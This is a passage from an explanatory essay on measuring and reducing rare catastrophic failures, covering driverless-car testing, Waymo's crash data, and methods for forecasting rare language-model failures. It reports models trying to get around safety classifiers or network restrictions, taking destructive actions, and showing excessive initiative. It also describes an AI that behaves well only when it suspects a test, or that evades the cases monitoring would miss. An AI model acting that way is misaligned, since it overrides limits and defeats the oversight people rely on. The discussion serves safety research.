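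*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes one possible counterexample, a model called StormGen that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the opening rainfall of a withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen often generated storms in the excluded range. But because the developers excluded combinations, the training data may still have included long storms and intense storms separately. StormGen also needed the instruction to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to predict whether a storm will be extreme.

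These models therefore fail on rare events mainly when no comparable event anywhere in their training data worked in the same way. They can often forecast a storm that is new to Dubai if similar storms have occurred elsewhere, although they may underestimate its peak. If the engineering assistant is similar, the accuracy of its answer about the unusual alloy depends on whether other materials in its training data fail by the same mechanism and about as severely.

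## How much testing would show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

Forecasters learn within days whether they were right about a storm, but the engineering assistant's developers want to know, before any catastrophic failure happens, that such failures are rare. The obvious method is to test the assistant many times and count the failures. A short calculation shows how many tests they would need.

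### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *r*, and the tests are independent draws from the cases it will meet in use. It passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This probability drops to 5% when *r* × *n* reaches about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure,

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*.

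Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above the limit, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the tests.

The developers would need three billion test requests without a catastrophe to show in this way that the assistant causes at most one per billion requests. That is three times as many requests as it answers after release. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need 4.7 billion. The assistant would also have to be much safer than the standard to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate were exactly one per billion, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through three billion requests without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 58 times lower.

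In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

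That would only show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would mean testing until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock find that some comparisons need hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

### Software that must almost never fail

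In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft control software, where a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years. If the engineers find a fault and fix it, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the count of hours starts again.

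Engineers who combine separately written programs to make failures rarer still need such a long test, to measure how often the programs fail together. Suppose two programs each fail in one hour out of 10,000, a rate that is fairly easy to test. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume independence, because separate teams of programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If just 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, the two fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

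Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After *n* clean tests, the plausibility of a rate *r* is proportional to *e*^(−*rn*), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record. Averaging the chance of passing *m* more tests over all these rates gives

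chance of passing the next *m* tests = *n* / (*n* + *m*).

If *m* equals *n*, this is one half. A billion requests without a disaster therefore support only an even chance that the next billion will pass without one. For a 99% chance, the developers would need 99 billion requests without a disaster.

The exact figure depends on the starting assumption. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, describe beliefs about a failure rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. After *k* failures in *n* tests, α becomes α + *k* and β becomes β + *n*. It follows that after *n* clean tests the chance of passing *m* more is

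((β + *n*) / (β + *n* + *m*))^α.

The 50% chance assumes that α is 1 and β is 0. If α is ½, which favours low failure rates before any testing, the chance is 71%.

In this formula, β acts like a number of clean tests that the developers credit to the system before testing it. A large β can justify great confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from β rather than from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini concluded roughly that testing can make someone very sure of extreme reliability only if they were nearly sure already. That prior confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works, and the selection argument is one attempt to justify it.

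All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble actual use. Morton and colleagues warn that testing some situations more than others can lead to the wrong conclusion, and that some situations are harder to test than others. A billion questions about pipes and boilers would meet the required number of tests but include almost nothing about the unusual alloy.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) name the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The events that matter are so improbable that most driving data contain almost no information about them. As a result, the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. Some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would mean less than one death per ten billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30 billion miles without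 a death.

Liu and Feng distinguish this from the *curse of dimensionality*, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. In city driving, these include the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. The two problems make each other worse. Traditional methods for simulating rare events work best with few variables, while deep learning can handle many variables but needs plenty of informative examples. Rarity therefore hampers training as well as testing, because the many uninformative cases obscure the few useful ones.

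### Making accidents common in a simulator

Developers can test much faster if they make dangerous situations more common than in real life and then correct for having done so. This method is *importance sampling*. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a scenario *x* in ordinary traffic and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Then

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the simulated runs that fail.

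The ratio gives each failure less weight if the simulator made its scenario more common. The estimate is exactly right on average, as long as *Q* gives some probability to every scenario in which the car can fail.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases, so the true collision rate is one per million trips. The developers make a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips, and they weight each collision by 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, to correct for this. In 10,000 trips they see about 500 collisions, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002/10,000, which matches the true rate of one per million. Its standard error is about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need over 500 million trips to be as precise.

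The gain is so large because the developers in the example already knew which situation was dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried to find the dangerous situations automatically for a system driving on a simulated motorway. They scored each run by how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. They then shifted the simulator towards the conditions of the most dangerous runs and repeated this. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary simulation. Even a factor of 20 would reduce 8.8 billion miles only to 440 million. Much of the remaining speed-up comes from running many simulations in parallel, faster than real time.

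The estimate also depends on *P*, which nobody knows exactly. O'Kelly and colleagues trained simulated drivers to imitate people in videos of motorway traffic, and they say the estimated accident rate is meaningful only if such data can reveal real human behaviour and road conditions. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the simulated ones, running more simulations will not correct the estimate.

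This kind of testing can also miss failures that nobody has thought of. Suppose the car in the example also crashes whenever a load falls off a truck, which happens on one trip in 100,000. The true collision rate is now 11 per million trips. If the developers make only pedestrians more common, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 simulated trips will include no falling load. The developers would then still estimate one collision per million trips, one-eleventh of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 4%.

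Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate a failure rate while the usual statistical checks look fine. They instead train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, if necessary too wide, and then estimate the probability of everything inside. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is too high but still correct if the classifier is poor. However, the guarantee that no failure falls outside the boundary requires that if a scenario causes a crash, making every factor more extreme also causes one. That is plausible for speed and distance, but much less so for a driving program that reacts differently once it detects an emergency. The method also assumes that the developers know the input distribution.

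### Searching for failures

Also in 2018, Uesato and another group of colleagues used the failures of earlier versions of a system to find failures in the final version. A well-trained driving system crashes too rarely in a simulator to show much about when it crashes, but weaker versions from earlier in its training crash often. The researchers trained a second model on those crashes to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final system mainly on those conditions. This found failures much faster than random testing, both in simulated driving and in controlling a simulated humanoid. Reweighting the results as before can also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

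The search works well only if the final system fails in situations like those where its weaker versions failed. That assumption is reasonable for a weakness that training reduced but didn't remove, but less so for one that appeared late in training. A failure that the search finds is real within the simulator, and developers can try to correct it by training on similar cases. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because the predictor may have steered the search to the wrong situations.

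In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the traffic around the car instead. In their method, *dense reinforcement learning*, simulated drivers learn to make dangerous moves when those moves are most likely to cause a crash. Such a driver learns nothing from most moments in traffic, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Liu and Feng had explained in theory why this helps in 2022. If only one sample in a million affects the average result, ignoring the rest leaves the average unchanged and can reduce its variance by a factor of at least a million. The result depends on an independence assumption, which they expect to hold best early in training. They add that the critical samples must include near misses as well as crashes, because the system also has to learn from what went right.

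Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of several orders of magnitude, far beyond the factor of 2 to 20. They could also surround a real car on a test track with virtual traffic. This is an important advance because Liu and Feng had noted that most earlier methods handled only short scenes with few road users. But the estimate still requires an accurate model of how often real drivers make each dangerous move. The simulated drivers can also expose only the failures that their moves can trigger, so a simulator without falling loads will miss the crashes those loads cause, however large the speed-up.

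### Waymo's crash record

Real roads do contain falling loads, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals from the counts, using the same exact Poisson method as Waymo.

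| Severity of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 of the most serious crashes over the same distance. Even the upper end of Waymo's interval is about 85% below the human rate, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference.

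The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate there of 0.22.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Even zero deaths would barely show that Waymo was better than that average. The average also includes motorways and country roads, which the Waymo figures leave out.

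Waymo selected and analysed these data itself, although it used legally required crash reports and published the data for others to check. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study of about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study found 81% fewer crashes with injuries than for human drivers, close to Waymo's figure of 82%. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

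Another objection is that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, as critics mentioned in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out. This is a fair reason not to conclude that Waymo drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them.

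Waymo also makes a version of the selection argument. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they often encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights. The company argues that its crash rate would not be so low if the cars could not handle these situations. This is convincing for dangers that happen every week. But Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases.

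### Stopped school buses

One such case came to light in September 2025, when an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. American drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

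Waymo's account of the cause is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The older feature caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

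The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it and reported no collisions. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a formal recall in December.

Because nobody was hit, the fault did not raise any of the crash rates in the table. A car that illegally passed every stopped school bus could keep a very low average crash rate until a child stepped out. The near misses gave the developers a chance to learn from the fault before anyone was hurt, and they took it within weeks.

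A targeted test would have needed relatively few trials. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violations would limit the failure rate to one in 1,000. But a traffic simulator that scores only collisions might have recorded all those illegal passes as successes. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests cover mistakes that people make, so they can miss errors that are rare among people, such as passing a stopped school bus because they think they are in its way.

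The fault also limits how far the 271.3 million miles can count as one long test. Waymo combines the miles from successive software versions, since separating them would leave too few per version for a statistical comparison. This is a sensible way to measure the service's past effect on safety, but for a new release *n* starts at zero unless the developers have good reason to believe the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

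## Can rare failures of language models be forecast from small tests?

Like a new release of Waymo's software, a new version of the engineering assistant has to be tested from scratch, so its developers would need another three billion clean tests. But developers can learn more from each test of a language model than from each mile of driving, because the model gives some probability to every answer it might write. They can measure how likely a dangerous answer was even when the model wrote a safe one.

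### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea. The method is based on a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour when it answers that query. Answers to the same query vary because the model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. If the assistant gives a dangerously high pressure limit in 3 of 1,000 answers to one question, the question's elicitation probability is about 0.3%, and a tester who asked it once would almost certainly not see the error.

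Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A billion users' queries will include worse ones than a small test did, and the method forecasts how much worse:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
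4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to smaller shares.

The case for using a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, once a score is high enough, raising it by a fixed amount divides the share of cases above it by about the same factor each time. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern. If they do, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

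Suppose the developers test 1,000 requests and find that −ln *p* halves with each tenfold rise:

| Rarity of the query | −ln *p* | Score | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| One in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.24 | 3% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 18% |

The first two rows come from the test, since the ten highest of its 1,000 scores cover the range from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the last two rows are forecasts. If the developers had asked each test question once, they would have had about a 1.5% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. But if users ask 100,000 questions once each, the line implies a 77% chance of at least one dangerous answer.

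The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line, which depends on only ten points. If −ln *p* fell by 40% instead of 50% with each tenfold rise, the last forecast would be 8% instead of 18%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For each substance, they chose one sentence containing harmful instructions and computed how likely the model was to write it. This takes little compute because it doesn't require generating any answers, but it misses the same instructions when they are worded differently.

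They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. These are good results for such small tests, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least three powers of ten on average.

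The direction of the error matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the worst of *n* queries exceeds the one-in-*n* level about 63% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of that level would be too low in most deployments, so a rate of 34% suggests that the line tends to predict too high.

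Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Another experiment tested for bad behavior without attempted misuse. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. The improvement was modest, and a multiple-choice answer may not match what a model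 does when it can act freely.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to the assistant's billion uses would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but testing it on a billion queries would be too expensive. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the results don't show whether the method works when the distribution of queries changes.

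### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Elicitation probabilities matter only if many apparently safe queries have a probability above zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that many do in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any trick to get around safety training. For each request, they first took one *greedy* answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

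| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With only one answer sampled per request, Llama-3.1-8B would appear about as safe as Phi-4, but repeated sampling showed that it gave harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests. Llama-3.1-8B also appeared safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request.

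Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes, which add up when each request is repeated many times. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, because a rate above about one in 50,000, if spread evenly, would have pushed Olmo's figure past 17.9%. Unless the judge was much less reliable on Llama's answers, false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's increase.

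Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a modified version of each model that gives harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer.

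That comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore gives good evidence for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but doesn't test the much smaller ones the method also reports. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on a proprietary model.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a query matters. They had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. A developer who tests one wording of the question about the chemical tank may therefore learn little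 about the other wordings.

A collection of estimates can predict the worst case. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten queries to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. Because they divided the rewrites at random, most requests probably had versions in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but weaker evidence for new subjects.

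### When the test misses a type of failure

New subjects are also the main weakness that Schwarzer and Niekum identify in the forecasting method. They divide its error into several parts. First, fitting a line to a few ranked scores makes the forecast too high on average for almost any practical test size, whatever the model. The second part depends on the shape of the tail. If high scores become rare faster than the straight line assumes, as in a bell curve, the forecast is even higher. If they become rare more slowly, the forecast is lower, which partly cancels the first error.

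A forecast can be dangerously low when the small test misses an entire type of failure. Suppose the table above describes ordinary requests, but one request in 10,000 concerns the unusual alloy, and the assistant answers half of those dangerously. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no alloy request. The developers would then forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 18%, and expect about 1.5 dangerous answers. But those 100,000 requests would include about ten alloy requests, each with an elicitation probability of 50%, which would add about five dangerous answers to the 1.5. The developers couldn't detect this from the ten highest test scores, because those scores all come from other types of request.

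No single correction for these errors works on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on about a million real chatbot conversations, including the toxicity of an answer and the probability that its next token was harmful. The shape of the tail varied greatly between scores and between test sizes.

They therefore propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They randomly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small set and compare its forecasts with the worst scores in the large one. The *forecastability loss* is a weighted sum of the squared forecast errors, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Each training step uses a new random division, so the model can't memorise which tasks are in which set.

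Training on this loss alone can correct a forecast that is too high by making the model fail more often, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that it often did. They therefore block every part of the training signal that would raise the risk on a task. When the forecast for a hard task is too low, the only direct way left to correct it is to make the model fail less on that task. They also add a penalty that keeps the model either close to its original behaviour or good at its original task.

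Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but a rare group were attacks optimised by a computer search. They set the proportions so that the small test almost never included these attacks and the large set almost always did.

Training with the forecastability loss reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both made leaks on the worst prompt extremely unlikely, but direct training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over a hundred times as much as training with the forecastability loss did.

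The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training with the forecastability loss cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for direct training. It did better only after a separate statistical correction to the forecasts, when the improvement was 52-fold compared with 26-fold. It also reduced the worst loss of reward on new grids to less than a third of the original.

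These results are encouraging for small, artificial problems. The passwords in the final test were new to the model, but the training pool had included the same rare types of attack. The remedy therefore helps when developers have examples of a rare type of failure that an ordinary test would miss. If nobody has thought of requests about the alloy, the training pool will contain none for the forecastability loss to use.

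### Estimates from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has been trying to estimate the probability of a failure without finding a query that causes it. The Center is particularly concerned about a system that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might fail so rarely that no search would find a failure, but researchers could still tell from its internal structure that it is more likely to fail than a harmless system.

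The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of such a forecast. Suppose an answer is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Roughly three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, while seeing the catastrophe would take about 10^18.

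The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli refused to make about separately written programs. If each of the other conditions held 1% of the time when the first did, the probability would be about one in 10^10, a hundred million times higher than the estimate. The Center's approach therefore requires an account of the network's structure that includes the important connections. This account may be as large as the network, and the Center wants an algorithm to use it rather than expecting people to understand it.

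Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested an early version of the idea on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial sources of text. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

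Wu and Hilton's main method based on internals records the network's final internal state on each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. They compared this method with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was clearly more accurate.

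But importance sampling fails if the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They also note that their experiments cover only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent, which is far from an assistant carrying out a harmful plan.

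Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found two further problems. First, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice. Second, two uncorrelated parts of an internal state can still depend on each other, and treating them as independent tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

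Parulekar and Liu's own method avoids the second assumption by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of the internal states pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. At each stage, the method discards the states below the threshold and generates new ones from those above it. But it relies on a fitted model of which internal states are typical, so errors in that model affect the estimate.

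When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, the new method was more accurate than the earlier one on two of the three transformers and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. The earlier method might therefore be the better choice for catastrophic failures, where underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it.

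The Alignment Research Center has turned to simpler networks. It now aims to match or beat random sampling for the same amount of computing, and it has done so for wide networks with random parameters. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that never runs the network. It starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer changes that distribution. With about as much computing as *N* samples would take, its error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*, or one in 100 million if *N* is a million.

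The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compared the algorithm with several alternatives at probabilities below 1/*N*. The algorithm did best. Ordinary sampling did worse than always estimating zero, because it usually returns zero too, and when it does find an example, its estimate is at least 1/*N*, which is far too high.

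This is progress on the mathematical problem, but random networks don't perform any useful task. The algorithm assumes that a layer's activity is close to a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can create more complicated departures that matter a lot, and the Center expects trained networks to be much harder to handle. The Center has ideas for extending the method, but developers can't yet use it to estimate how often an assistant would give a dangerous answer.

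### Rates that developers publish

AI companies publish some rates of severe actions, mostly from tests or monitoring, in their *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Such a test concentrates on situations where a destructive action is possible, so 0.8% is not the rate in ordinary use.

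Other results compare models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was "comparably low" to its predecessor's, with increases in some areas, including excessive initiative when operating a computer. OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on prompts representative of real use and sorted its misaligned actions by severity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, reads the results as somewhat worse than GPT-5.4's, possibly because the newer model acts more aggressively in general.

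Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the closest figure to a rate in real use. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs contained such attempts, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5, and in each case the model was trying to complete the user's task. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 100,000 attempts in a billion outputs. The figure counts only the attempts that the monitoring detected, and use inside an AI company may differ from use elsewhere.

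Anthropic's monitoring found no malicious actions and no attempts to evade oversight. How much this rules out depends on how many outputs the monitoring covered and how reliably it would detect such actions. By the rule of three, finding none in ten million outputs would put an upper bound on the rate of about three in ten million if the monitoring caught every case, or six in ten million if it caught half. If a model could recognise which of these actions the monitoring would miss and took only those, the monitoring would find none whatever the true rate.

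## Can training be made to count rare, costly cases?

To remove the engineering assistant's failures, rather than only measure how often they happen, developers have to change what training optimises. By Markov's inequality, assigning a large loss to each catastrophe would limit how often catastrophes happen, but only if training can reduce that loss on cases outside the training data.

### Giving rare cases more weight

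The simplest remedy is *reweighting*. Suppose requests about the unusual alloy make up one in 10,000 training requests, or 1,000 of the ten million, but will make up one in 100 after release. The developers multiply the loss on each request by *q*/*p*, its kind's share in deployment divided by its share in training, so each alloy request counts 100 times. They then minimise

weighted training loss = (1/*n*) × sum of (*q*/*p*) × loss.

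For a fixed model, the expected value of this sum equals the mean loss in deployment, as long as training includes every kind of request that occurs there. If a kind is absent from training, it has no loss to multiply, so the sum leaves it out.

The weights can also lose their effect as training continues, even when the data includes the rare cases. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The language model BERT showed the same pattern on pairs of sentences.

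A small model has to get some training cases wrong, and the weight each case gets in the loss influences which ones. A large network can get them all right, which leaves no errors for the weights to influence. If the assistant's loss on every alloy request in training is 0, multiplying it by 100 still gives 0.

Log loss never reaches 0, so weighting a case always has some effect, but its effect on the boundary between the classes shrinks as training continues. For a simple linear classifier, the log loss on a correctly classified case is about *e*^(−*sd*), where *d* is the case's distance from the boundary and *s* is the overall size of the parameters. Since ln 256 is about 5.5, a weight of 256 has the same effect as moving the case 5.5/*s* closer to the boundary. Training keeps increasing *s*, because larger parameters lower the loss on every correctly classified case, so this shift shrinks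 towards zero and eventually only the positions of the cases determine the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

A penalty on large parameters (*L2 regularisation*) stops *s* from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did too, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. The effect of a weight of 100 therefore depends on a penalty that developers set for other reasons.

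The result applies less clearly to the early training of large language models, which process most text only a few times and can't reach zero loss on it. Even BERT needed more than 100 passes before its most heavily weighted versions stabilised, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. The danger is greater when developers repeatedly train a large model on a small set of hazardous requests, because it can memorise them all.

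### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average over all cases with the average for whichever group is doing worst. Developers first sort the training cases into groups, then minimise

largest, over all groups, of the mean loss within the group.

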